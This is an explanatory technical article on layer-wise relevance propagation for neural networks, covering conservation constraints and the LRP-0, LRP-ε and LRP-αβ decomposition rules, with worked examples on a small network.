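# Relevance decomposition rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: how relevance is split into messages and summed across layers

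## What relevance propagation explains, and a small network to follow

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the number the network computed for one input, such as the score for "cat" on a photograph, and divides it among the parts of the input, in this case the pixels. LRP works backward through the network one layer at a time, and at each step a formula called the decomposition rule determines how much each unit in the layer below receives. Researchers have proposed several rules, which can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

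### Neurons, layers and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a factor (the weight), adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, which then serves as an input to other neurons. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP, write the computation in three formulas:

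z_ij = x_i w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

x_j = g(z_j)

Here x_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j. Their product z_ij is the contribution of i to j. The pre-activation z_j is the sum of all contributions to j plus the bias b_j, and the activation function g turns it into the activation x_j. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Nonlinear functions like this make explanation hard, because without them any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and we could read off what each input added.

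Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as pixel values, and the last holds the output. Of two neighbouring layers, the one nearer the input is called the lower layer and the other the upper layer. The forward pass computes the activations layer by layer, from input to output. Training sets the weights and biases beforehand, and LRP does not change them. Bach and colleagues, for example, applied their method to a trained image network that they had downloaded with a public software package.

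A network that sorts images into many classes usually has one output neuron per class, whose raw score is called a logit. The softmax function then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for a family of image models, starts its backward pass from the logit of the chosen class. The logit is more convenient to divide up than the probability, because the probability depends on the logits of all the classes. For example, the probability of "cat" can fall just because the score for "dog" has risen.

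### Contribution and sensitivity

Bach and colleagues wanted to know how much each pixel in an individual image counts for or against a classification result. They assign every pixel a number, called its relevance. Positive relevance represents evidence that the object is present, and negative relevance represents evidence that it is absent. The relevances should add up to the score, at least approximately.

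Researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap, a picture the size of the original in which colour encodes relevance. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues divided all values by the largest absolute value in the image, which put them between −1 and 1, then coloured positive values yellow to red, negative values blue and values near zero green. This makes the pictures readable but discards the scale, so the same deep red in two heatmaps can stand for very different amounts of relevance. A colour photograph has three input numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) pools their relevances into one value before drawing the map.

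Several earlier methods built their maps from derivatives instead. The derivative of the score with respect to one input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all inputs. Sensitivity analysis, or saliency, ranks the inputs by their derivatives, sometimes after squaring them or dropping their signs. This is a reasonable measure of importance for some purposes, but it doesn't measure how much each input added to the score.

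Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, showed the difference with a classifier that doubles its two inputs and adds them. The input pairs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give 4, the first as 6 − 2 and the second as −2 + 6. Both derivatives are 2 in each case, so sensitivity analysis produces the same explanation for both, although the first input is responsible for the positive result in one case and the second input in the other. The terms of the sum show which input is responsible, since they are 6 and −2 for the first pair and −2 and 6 for the second.

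Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that, for any such weighted sum, the natural relevance of input p is the term x_p w_p, while sensitivity analysis returns w_p² or |w_p|. The sensitivity scores omit the activation x_p, so they don't show whether the feature was present. In their example, a photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity map highlights parts of the empty street. This is correct for a sensitivity map, since painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the scooter score. The LRP map highlights parts of the scooter.

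Bach and colleagues also objected to the gradient on geometric grounds. They wanted to explain a prediction relative to the point of greatest uncertainty, where the score is exactly zero and a yes/no classifier could go either way. The gradient at the input gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its negative gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. Following either direction need not lead to a nearby point with score zero, and the value of a function at a point has no direct relation to its slope there.

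This argument depends on zero being a meaningful score, as it is for a classifier that answers "yes" above zero and "no" below. A network with a thousand classes picks the class with the largest logit, and a logit of zero marks no boundary, so it is less natural to ask "why this score and not zero". Zero also matters in the input. A pixel with the value 0 contributes 0 · w = 0 to every neuron above it, even where its darkness distinguishes the object. For this reason, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, class LRP among the methods with an implicit baseline, meaning a reference point that the user does not choose. If the inputs are standardized so that their average is zero, the reference is the average state, which may never occur.

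Higgs and colleagues measured how much contribution and sensitivity differ in practice. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation toy model of chaotic weather, and computed explanations at 500 points for each pair of input and output. The correlation between the sensitivity scores and the scores from LRP and its close relatives was between −0.08 and 0.02. When they ignored the signs, it rose to at most 0.35. Part of the gap probably arises because the standardized inputs are negative about half the time, and a contribution changes sign with its input while a derivative does not. Even so, a user who mistook one kind of score for the other would get the direction of an influence wrong about half the time.

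Sensitivity methods such as saliency sometimes identify the relevant inputs more reliably than LRP. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on artificial gene networks with planted signals. When the signal ran through a whole pathway of genes, LRP placed 72% of its total attribution on the right genes, compared with 46% for saliency. When the label depended on whether a single gene's value was above or below zero, saliency ranked that gene first every time, while LRP did so only 70% of the time. The zero baseline may explain the second result, since a decisive gene with a value near zero contributes little, however strongly the output reacts to it.

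### Where the method came from

The idea of passing contributions down through a network is slightly older than LRP. In 2013 Landecker and colleagues proposed contribution propagation to find what portion of a classifier's output came from each input. They designed it for a type of image network whose layers alternate between matching patterns and taking maxima, with a linear classifier on top. The terms of the classifier's sum are the contributions of the topmost features. Each node then passes its contribution to the nodes that feed it, in fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and each lower node sums the amounts it receives from above. A node that takes a maximum passes its whole contribution to its largest input.

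They tried it on a network that classified images as chairs or dalmatians with 94% accuracy. They found by eye that in 5 of 60 test images, the background appeared to contribute more to the correct answer than the animal or the chair did. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, and catching such cases is still one of the main reasons for using methods of this kind.

Bach and colleagues published LRP two years later. Samek and colleagues list both methods among the decomposition approaches, and both use the same core idea that a neuron matters if it contributes to neurons that themselves matter. LRP is broader in two respects. It allows negative shares, so an input can count against a result at any layer. Bach and colleagues also defined it by a set of constraints, chiefly that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, rather than by a single formula. They proposed more than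 one formula, and later papers have added others. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from Fraunhofer HHI, where the method began, researchers have since extended LRP to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and to clustering.

*CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to find the neurons in multilingual language models that serve one language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies it while a model is generating an answer, to reduce invented content. Outside language, Higgs and colleagues (2026) use it on forecasts of a chaotic system, and Higgins and colleagues (2026) use it on gene data from breast cancer.

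### A network small enough to compute by hand

Image networks have too many neurons to work through a rule by hand. The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and one output, which is enough to show what each rule does.

The inputs are x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The hidden neuron h1 has weights 2 on x1 and −1 on x2, and h2 has weights −1 on x1 and 3 on x2. Both use ReLU. The output is f = 2·h1 − 1·h2, with no activation after it, as is usual for a logit. All biases are zero.

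The forward pass takes three lines:

h1 = max(0, 2·2 − 1·1) = max(0, 3) = 3

h2 = max(0, −1·2 + 3·1) = max(0, 1) = 1

f = 2·3 − 1·1 = 5

The network has six connections and therefore six contributions.

| Lower neuron i | Upper neuron j | Activation x_i | Weight w_ij | Contribution z_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | h1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | h1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x1 | h2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| x2 | h2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
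| h1 | f | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| h2 | f | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The contributions to each upper neuron add up to its pre-activation: 4 − 1 = 3 for h1, −2 + 3 = 1 for h2, and 6 − 1 = 5 for f. Both hidden pre-activations are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. If x2 were 5 and x1 still 2, the pre-activation of h1 would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the ReLU would set h1 to zero.

Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 gives h1 = 3.2 and h2 = 0.9, and the output rises from 5 to 5.5. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 gives h1 = 2.9 and h2 = 1.3, and the output falls from 5 to 4.5. The derivatives are therefore 5 and −5, so the two inputs are equally important by size. Their squares add up to 50, which is the squared length of the gradient, not the output of 5. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the general point that sensitivity scores decompose the local variation of the function, not its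 value. The derivatives also hold only near the original input. If x1 rises from 2 to 4, a slope of 5 would give an output of 15, but h2 switches off along the way and the actual output is 14.

Dividing the 5 between x1 and x2 requires going through the hidden neurons, where the signs of the contributions matter. The input x1 contributes 4 to h1, which raises the output. It also contributes −2 to h2, and because h2 lowers the output, reducing h2 raises the output further. The decomposition rules differ in whether, and how much, they credit x1 for this second effect, so the table gives the contribution along each connection but does not determine the total relevance of x1.

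### Letters and indices

From here on, i stands for the lower neuron and j for the upper one. R_j is the relevance of neuron j, the part of the output that LRP assigns to it for this input. R_{i←j} is the message from j to i, the part of R_j that goes down to i. The arrow points in the direction relevance travels, opposite to the forward pass. Relevance starts at the top as the output itself, so R_f = 5 in the small network.

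The original papers use different notation, so it helps to check the letters before reading them. Bach and colleagues use i and k with activations a_i in the first half of their article, then switch to i and j with activations x_i in the part on neural networks. They also call both z_ij and z_j "pre-activations", while here only z_j has that name. Higgs and colleagues write j for the lower neuron and k for the upper. *HiLRP* reverses i and j, with j for the lower neuron and i for the upper, which is the easiest variant to misread. The paper on hallucinations writes relevance as Φ. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) writes it as μ, and a node v divides its share among its predecessors u.

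## Messages between neurons and the two sums they must satisfy

Bach and colleagues define one message R_{i←j} for each connection, passed from a neuron j to one of its inputs i. The small network therefore has six messages, two from the output to the hidden neurons and four from the hidden neurons to the inputs.

A hidden neuron receives messages from the layer above and sends messages to the layer below. LRP has one sum for each side.

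### One sum for sending, one for receiving

The outgoing condition covers the messages that a neuron sends. Fix an upper neuron j and add up its messages to all the neurons i that feed it:

Σ_i R_{i←j} = R_j

Neuron j must pass down exactly the relevance it has.

The incoming definition covers the messages that a neuron receives. Fix a lower neuron i and add up the messages from all the neurons j that it feeds:

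R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}

The two formulas are easy to confuse because every message appears once in each. The incoming sum defines R_i, the relevance of lower neuron i, so it always holds. The outgoing messages can fail to add up to R_j, because R_j already has a value when neuron j sends them.

Bach and colleagues illustrate both sums with a network of seven neurons, where 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, 4, 5 and 6 are hidden and 7 is the output. Neuron 3 feeds only neurons 5 and 6, so its relevance is R_3 = R_{3←5} + R_{3←6}. Neuron 4 takes input only from neurons 1 and 2, so the messages it sends must satisfy R_4 = R_{1←4} + R_{2←4}.

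### Why the layer total stays the same

Together, the two sums keep the total relevance of every layer equal to the output score. The proof takes one line:

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_i R_{i←j} = Σ_i Σ_j R_{i←j} = Σ_i R_i

The first step uses the outgoing condition to replace each R_j with the sum of the messages that j sends. The next step changes the order of summation. If we arrange the messages in a table with one column per upper neuron and one row per lower neuron, the total is the same whether we add by columns or by rows. The last step uses the incoming definition, by which each row adds up to the relevance of a lower neuron.

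The relevances in the top layer add up to the score, f(x). Each pair of neighbouring layers conserves this total, so the input relevances also add up to f(x). *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which applies LRP to a type of recurrent network, describes this as local conservation that produces conservation first between layers and then across the whole network. This assumes that connections run only between neighbouring layers, so skip connections, which jump over layers, need extra care.

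If we divide an image into regions and add up the relevance within each, the region totals add up to the score, because relevance is conserved. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* uses such totals to study networks that play Atari video games. It adds up the relevance at each height of the screen and plots the totals over time to show how the network's focus moves during play.

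The outgoing condition is stricter than requiring the layer totals to match. Suppose the small network's hidden neurons, h1 and h2, have relevances 6 and −1. If h1 sent messages totalling 7 and h2 sent messages totalling −2, the inputs would still receive the correct total of 5, even though neither neuron had passed on its own relevance. Bach and colleagues rule this out by making the per-neuron sums the main constraints of LRP.

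### The general form of a rule

The simplest way to meet the outgoing condition is to fix shares that add up to 1. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, write every message as v_ij R_j, where v_ij is the share of neuron i and Σ_i v_ij = 1. To obtain such shares, we can choose some measure q_ij of how much i contributes to j and divide it by its total. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* gives the resulting formula:

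R_{i←j} = (q_ij / Σ_{i'} q_{i'j}) · R_j

Here i' runs over all the neurons that feed j, including i. The choice of q is the decomposition rule. For any q, the numerators add up to the denominator, so the outgoing condition holds as long as the denominator is not zero.

Setting q_ij = z_ij gives LRP-0, and keeping only the positive contributions gives the z+ rule. Setting every q_ij to 1 divides the relevance equally among the inputs. The formula also covers max-pooling neurons, which output their largest input. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* assigns all their relevance to that input, so q = 1 for it and q = 0 for the others. LRP-αβ combines two fractions of this kind, one for positive and one for negative contributions, so it fits the form v_ij R_j more directly.

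In all these cases the shares depend on the weights and the forward pass but not on R_j, so if R_j doubles, every message from j doubles too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes LRP as one backward recursion in which the rules change only the shares.

### LRP-0 on the small network

Bach and colleagues arrive at LRP-0 by looking at what happens in the forward pass. Neuron i adds z_ij to the input of neuron j, so it should receive a proportional part of j's relevance:

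R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

They first write the denominator as the sum of the contributions, and later as the full pre-activation, including the bias. The small network has no biases, so the two versions agree. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023), which describes an R package, calls LRP-0 the simple rule and presents most other rules as variations on it.

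The output has relevance 5 and receives contributions of 6 from h1 and −1 from h2. Their shares are 6/5 and −1/5, so the messages are 6 and −1. In this first step the messages equal the contributions because the output's relevance equals its pre-activation. Each hidden neuron feeds only the output, so it receives only one message, and R_h1 = 6 and R_h2 = −1.

The next step down produces four messages.

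| From | To | Contribution z_ij | Pre-activation z_j | Share | R_j | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 6 | 8 |
| h1 | x2 | −1 | 3 | −1/3 | 6 | −2 |
| h2 | x1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| h2 | x2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The outgoing condition holds for both hidden neurons, since 8 − 2 = 6 and 2 − 3 = −1. The incoming definition gives the input relevances:

R_x1 = 8 + 2 = 10

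R_x2 = −2 − 3 = −5

The input relevances add up to 5, the output score. LRP-0 gives x1 credit for reducing the activation of h2, the neuron that lowers the output. This credit is the message of 2 from h2 to x1, which makes up a fifth of x1's relevance.

### Why a message can change sign

Under LRP-0, an input's share is negative whenever its contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total. Bach and colleagues say such an input "fires against the overall trend" of the neuron above. For example, x2 contributes −1 to h1's total of 3, so its share is negative. Since h1 has positive relevance, the message to x2 is also negative.

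The message from h2 to x1 shows the same effect with a negative relevance. The contribution of x1 to h2 is −2 and h2's total is 1, so the share is −2. Multiplying this share by h2's relevance of −1 gives a message of +2. The other input, x2, contributes 3 to h2 and receives a message of −3. The sign of a message therefore depends on the signs of the contribution, the neuron's total and the neuron's relevance.

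If some shares are negative, the others must add up to more than 1. For example, the neuron h1 has a relevance of 6 and sends 8 to x1 and −2 to x2. So a relevance of 10 can be correct even when the score being explained is 5. The absolute values of the relevances add up to 5 at the output, 7 in the hidden layer and 15 at the input, while the signed total is 5 in every layer. Conservation doesn't limit the size of individual relevances, which can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the rule then divides by a pre-activation close to zero.

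Bach and colleagues regard the sign change as a property of this formula. They note that other architectures allow something similar, but they do not make it a constraint on LRP.

### The backward pass step by step

For a network with any number of layers, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the forward pass on the input and store the activations and pre-activations.
2. Choose the output neuron to explain. Set its relevance to its score and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
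3. For each neuron j in the upper layer, compute the shares with the chosen rule and multiply them by R_j. This gives the messages.
4. For each neuron i in the lower layer, add up the messages it receives. This gives R_i.
5. Treat the lower layer as the new upper layer, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the input layer has its relevances.

The order matters because a neuron can send messages only after it has received all the messages sent to it. Koenen and Wright point out that methods of this type need only one ordinary forward pass and one modified backward pass. Many methods that treat the network as a black box have to run it repeatedly on altered copies of the input, which is slow for large images.

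A program doesn't need to store each message separately. *Neural network interpretability with layer-wise relevance propagation* (2024) breaks the step from one layer to the next into four operations. For LRP-0 without biases they are:

z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij

s_j = R_j / z_j

c_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

R_i = x_i c_i

This works because every message to neuron i contains the same factor x_i, so the program can add up the rest first and multiply by x_i at the end. In the small network, s is 6/3 = 2 for h1 and −1/1 = −1 for h2. Then c is 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 5 for x1 and (−1)·2 + 3·(−1) = −5 for x2. Multiplying by the activations 2 and 1 gives 10 and −5, as before. The values of c are also the derivatives of the output with respect to x1 and x2, as is the case for LRP-0 on ReLU networks like this one. For some other rules, the paper keeps the same four operations but modifies each weight w_ij and adds a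 small constant to z_j.

The same step has a compact matrix form. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, put the shares into a propagation matrix T, with one row for each lower neuron and one column for each upper neuron. If r_upper and r_lower are the lists of relevances in the two layers, then

r_lower = T · r_upper

For the step from the hidden layer to the inputs, the matrix has the row (4/3, −2) for x1 and the row (−1/3, 3) for x2. Multiplying it by the hidden relevances (6, −1) gives

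R_x1 = (4/3)·6 + (−2)·(−1) = 10

R_x2 = (−1/3)·6 + 3·(−1) = −5

Each column adds up to 1, which is the outgoing condition in matrix form. The rows add up to −2/3 and 8/3, and nothing restricts these sums. The multiplication adds up what each lower neuron receives from all the upper ones, as the incoming definition requires.

Because each column of shares adds up to 1, as probabilities do, Xiong and colleagues call the proportion of the relevance at j that passes to i a conditional relevance. They show that relevances obey the usual laws for adding and multiplying probabilities. They also divide the output relevances by their total, so that the relevances in every layer add up to 1. They require this total to be positive, so the division changes the scale of the explanation but not the ranking of the inputs.

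Unlike probabilities, relevances can be negative. With the z+ rule, all the shares are between 0 and 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities that a random walker starting at the output steps to each neuron below. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* calls such shares a backward transition law. LRP-0 shares can't be read this way because they can take values such as 4/3 or −2, which aren't valid probabilities.

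### Where the activation function enters

The formula for the LRP-0 message does not include the activation function g. Bach and colleagues explain that, once R_j is fixed, its split among the inputs does not depend on g. This holds for any neuron that adds up terms, each of which depends on a single input, and then applies a function to the total. Because the function acts only on the total, it does not change how much each input contributes relative to the others.

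The activation function still affects the explanation through R_j. It determines the activation x_j, which determines what neuron j contributes to the layer above and therefore how much relevance j receives.

Both effects appear when x2 is 5 instead of 1 and the ReLU switches h1 off. The shares at h1 are 4/(−1) = −4 for x1 and (−5)/(−1) = 5 for x2. But h1 now contributes nothing to the output, so it has relevance 0 and sends two messages of 0. The other hidden neuron, h2, has the value 13. The output is −13, and h2 divides its relevance of −13 into 2 for x1 and −15 for x2.

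Without the ReLU, h1 has an activation of −1 and contributes −2 to the output, which becomes −15. The relevance of h1 is then −2, which splits into 8 for x1 and −10 for x2. With or without the ReLU, x1 receives −4 times h1's relevance and x2 receives 5 times, but with the ReLU that relevance is zero.

LRP-0 never differentiates g, so Bach and colleagues can apply it even to activation functions that jump or have no derivative. But they justify the ratio z_ij / z_j specifically for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, which never decrease and are zero at zero. The value at zero probably matters because a neuron with g(0) = 0.5, such as one with the logistic function, is active even when it receives no input, so its contributions don't account for its whole activation.

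Some neurons do not begin with a sum of separate terms. Binder and colleagues studied one such case, local renormalization, which divides a neuron's value by a quantity that depends on its neighbours. They kept the message form v_ij R_j but needed another way to find the shares v_ij.

### Why conservation does not determine the explanation

Many different sets of relevances add up to the same score, and Bach and colleagues give a simple example of a bad one. Take a classifier whose score is a sum of terms, one for each input, plus a bias. Give each input a part of the score in proportion to the absolute value of its term:

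R_i = f(x) · |term_i| / Σ_{i'} |term_{i'}|

The relevances add up to f(x), as required. However, the fractions are never negative, so no input's relevance can have the opposite sign to the score. If the classifier finds a cat, every pixel counts as evidence for a cat or as neutral. Bach and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many classification problems. For such a classifier, they prefer to give each input its own signed term plus an equal share of the bias.

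The same idea gives a rule for the small network if we set q_ij = |z_ij|. The output then sends 5·6/7 ≈ 4.29 to h1 and 5·1/7 ≈ 0.71 to h2. h1 divides its relevance 4 to 1 between x1 and x2, and h2 divides its relevance 2 to 3. The result is about 3.71 for x1 and 1.29 for x2, compared with 10 and −5 under LRP-0. Both results add up to 5, and both rules satisfy the two sums at every neuron, but x2 counts for the output under this rule and against it under LRP-0.

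In fact, the two sums allow any pair of input relevances that adds up to 5. Let a be the message from h1 to x1 and b the message from h2 to x1. The outgoing condition fixes the messages to x2 as 6 − a and −1 − b. The incoming definition then gives

R_x1 = a + b

R_x2 = 5 − (a + b)

Since a and b can take any value, so can R_x1. For example, relevances of 1000 and −995 satisfy the sums. The sums restrict the relevances more when connections are missing. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, a neuron in a lower layer typically depends on only a small patch of the image. The outgoing condition keeps the relevance the neuron passes on within that patch but doesn't determine how that relevance is spread there.

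Bach and colleagues suggest an optional ordering constraint to narrow the choice further. It applies to neurons j whose relevance and total contribution are both positive:

if 0 < z_ij < z_i'j, then R_{i←j} ≤ R_{i'←j}

If two inputs both contribute positively to the same neuron, the one with the larger contribution must receive at least as much relevance as the other. They state that their own formulas for neural networks satisfy this condition.

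This constraint is quite weak. No neuron in the small network has two positive contributions, so the constraint rules out nothing there. It also permits the rule based on absolute values, since a larger positive contribution has a larger absolute value. It allows ties, so even equal shares satisfy it. The bad example fails a separate requirement, that the sign of a relevance should match the direction of the evidence. Bach and colleagues state this requirement in words, and to check it, one needs some independent idea of what counts as evidence.

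Like the rule based on absolute values in Bach and colleagues' example, the z+ rule has no negative shares, so when it is used throughout a network, no input can have a relevance with the opposite sign to the score. Bach and colleagues criticized this property, but later practice has not always avoided it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* describes the z+ rule as particularly suitable for ReLU networks. However, the z+ rule gives opposing inputs no share, while the rule based on absolute values gives them a larger share the more strongly they oppose.

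Because Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints, algorithms with different results can all count as LRP. Even their own algorithm for neural networks offers two formulas for computing the messages, now known as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Two people who report an "LRP heatmap" of the same prediction may therefore have computed different things. Checking that each heatmap adds up to the score won't show which rule suits the network better.

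## The main decomposition rules, one by one

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their signed contributions. Most other rules for weighted sums change this formula to fix a particular problem. Some separate positive from negative contributions, and others ignore the activations. The examples below use the same small network, with inputs 2 and 1, hidden activations 3 and 1 and an output of 5. The network has no biases, so the formulas omit them.

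### LRP-0 and small denominators

Under LRP-0, the message is (z_ij / z_j) · R_j, which gives the small network's inputs relevances of 10 and −5. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this rule treats positive and negative contributions equally.

Its weakness, as Bach and colleagues point out, is that a small z_j can make the messages arbitrarily large. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 4 and −3.9 that add up to 0.1. The shares are then 40 and −39, and a relevance of 6 is split into messages of 240 and −234.

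In a ReLU network, R_j usually shrinks along with z_j, which limits how large the messages become. If x2 were 3.9, h1 would have these contributions and an activation of 0.1. It would add only 0.2 to the output, so LRP-0 would give it a relevance of 0.2 and its messages would be 8 and −7.8. The messages can grow much larger with a logistic activation function, because the activation is still about 0.52 when the total is 0.1. With the same outgoing weight of 2, the neuron's relevance would be about 1.05 and its messages about 42 and −41.

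The formula is undefined when z_j is zero, whatever the activation function. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP, adds 0.000000001 to the denominator even in the layers that use LRP-0.

### LRP-ε

Bach and colleagues' first remedy was to keep the denominator away from zero with a constant ε, which they call a stabilizer:

R_{i←j} = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant has the same sign as z_j because a positive constant could cancel a negative total. For instance, if z_j = −0.5 and ε = 0.5, plain addition would give zero, which the rule is meant to prevent. Bach and colleagues treat a total of zero as positive. This matters in code because the usual sign function returns 0 at zero, so nothing would be added. Montavon's program adds ε without a sign, which is safe in his ReLU network because neurons with a negative total are inactive and have no relevance to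 pass on.

For a given R_j, the LRP-ε message is the LRP-0 message multiplied by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). This factor is the same for all inputs of a neuron, so the rule preserves the signs of the neuron's messages and the ratios between them. It shrinks the messages more when |z_j| is small.

In the small network with ε = 1, the factor is 5/6 for the output, 3/4 for h1 and 1/2 for h2. The hidden relevances are

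R_h1 = (6/6) · 5 = 5

R_h2 = (−1/6) · 5 ≈ −0.83

and the input relevances are

R_x1 = (4/4) · 5 + (−2/2) · (−0.83) ≈ 5.83

R_x2 = (−1/4) · 5 + (3/2) · (−0.83) ≈ −2.5

x1 keeps 58% of its LRP-0 relevance and x2 keeps 50%. The share is lower for x2 because more of its relevance comes through h2, which has the smaller total. The input relevances add up to only 3.33, and ε absorbs the rest.

Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the effect as sparsification, since the rule pushes the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs toward zero. Koenen and Wright say that a larger ε leaves only the most salient relevances and makes the explanation less noisy. As ε grows without bound, it absorbs all the relevance. With ε = 100, the small network's inputs receive about 0.012 and −0.004. If the software divides all values by the largest one, a heatmap won't show this loss, because the inputs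 will still appear as a strong positive and a weaker negative.

Whether a given ε is large depends on the size of the pre-activations. Adding an ε of 1 barely changes a pre-activation of 1,000 but makes one of 0.01 about a hundred times larger. Montavon therefore scales ε to each layer. He multiplies the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations, a kind of average size, by 0.1 in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.25 in VGG-16, a standard image network. Koenen and Wright use a fixed value of 0.01 when they check their software against other packages.

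### LRP-αβ

Bach and colleagues also wanted a stable rule that doesn't leak relevance into a constant. Their second remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of most later papers, the message is

R_{i←j} = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_{i'} z_{i'j}⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_{i'} z_{i'j}⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ = max(0, z) keeps a positive contribution and sets a negative one to zero, while z⁻ = min(0, z) does the opposite. The numerator and denominator of the second fraction are both negative or zero, so the fraction is never negative. The rule distributes α · R_j among the inputs with positive contributions, in proportion to those contributions, and distributes −β · R_j among the inputs with negative contributions in the same way. Because positive and negative contributions never cancel in a denominator, a small z_j no longer causes large shares.

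With α = 2 and β = 1, the first step on the small network is

R_h1 = 2 · (6/6) · 5 = 10

R_h2 = −1 · (−1/−1) · 5 = −5

The two hidden neurons then send four messages:

h1 to x1: 2 · (4/4) · 10 = 20

h1 to x2: −1 · (−1/−1) · 10 = −10

h2 to x1: −1 · (−2/−2) · (−5) = 5

h2 to x2: 2 · (3/3) · (−5) = −10

This gives R_x1 = 20 + 5 = 25 and R_x2 = −10 − 10 = −20. The total is still 5, but both relevances are much larger in magnitude than under LRP-0.

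Samek and colleagues report that these settings produce sharp, nice-looking heatmaps and work well for a wide range of networks. They also value the negative relevances, which show evidence in the image against the prediction. However, a heatmap's appearance is weak evidence that it is correct, and two properties of the rule can distort the negative relevances.

In LRP-αβ, α and β fix the balance between positive and negative messages in advance, however small the negative contributions are. If the weight from h2 to the output were −0.01 instead of −1, the output would be 5.99, and h2 would have lowered it by only 0.01. LRP-0 would give h2 a relevance of −0.01, but LRP-αβ would give it −5.99, because h2 is the only neuron with a negative contribution and so receives the whole negative part.

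The other problem appears when the neuron's total is negative. Suppose an output neuron has contributions of 3 and −4, so that its score is −1. LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 3 and −4. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contribution receives 2 · (−1) = −2 and the negative one receives −1 · (−1) = 1, so each input's relevance has the opposite sign to its effect on the score. In a ReLU network, active hidden neurons always have positive totals, so the problem mainly concerns negative output scores.

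### Two conventions for α and β

Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign between the two fractions and required α + β = 1:

R_{i←j} = (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j

In this version, z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions, including the positive or negative part of the bias. Both Samek and colleagues and Samek, Arras and colleagues use the minus sign with the constraint α − β = 1. Their β is the negative of the original β, so their common setting α = 2, β = 1 corresponds to α = 2, β = −1 in the 2015 formula.

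The original convention is still in use. Koenen and Wright keep α + β = 1 in their R package, so choosing α = 2 means β = −1. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* also prints the formula with a plus sign, but it uses α = 1 and β = 0 for its Atari-playing networks, and the two conventions agree for those values.

Mixing the conventions leads to serious errors. If we put α = 2 and β = 1 into the formula with the plus sign, each neuron passes on three times its relevance. The small network's inputs then receive 25 and 20, a total of 45 instead of 5, and x2 appears to support the output.

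Bach and colleagues give α = β = 1/2 as an example. With these values, their formula assigns 2.5 to both inputs of the small network, so a neuron that opposes the output still receives positive relevance. The formula with the minus sign assigns them 2.5 and −2.5, which add up to zero because each neuron sends out equal positive and negative amounts.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. It argues that studies should report the assumptions behind their attributions, including the conservation rule. For LRP-αβ, it would make sense to report the sign convention along with α and β.

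### How absolute relevance grows

When β is above zero, LRP-αβ can multiply the total absolute relevance at every layer while the signed total stays the same. A neuron with contributions of both signs sends α · R_j to the inputs with positive contributions and −β · R_j to those with negative contributions. Because α = 1 + β, the signed total is (α − β) · R_j = R_j, and the absolute total is (α + β) · |R_j| = (1 + 2β) · |R_j|.

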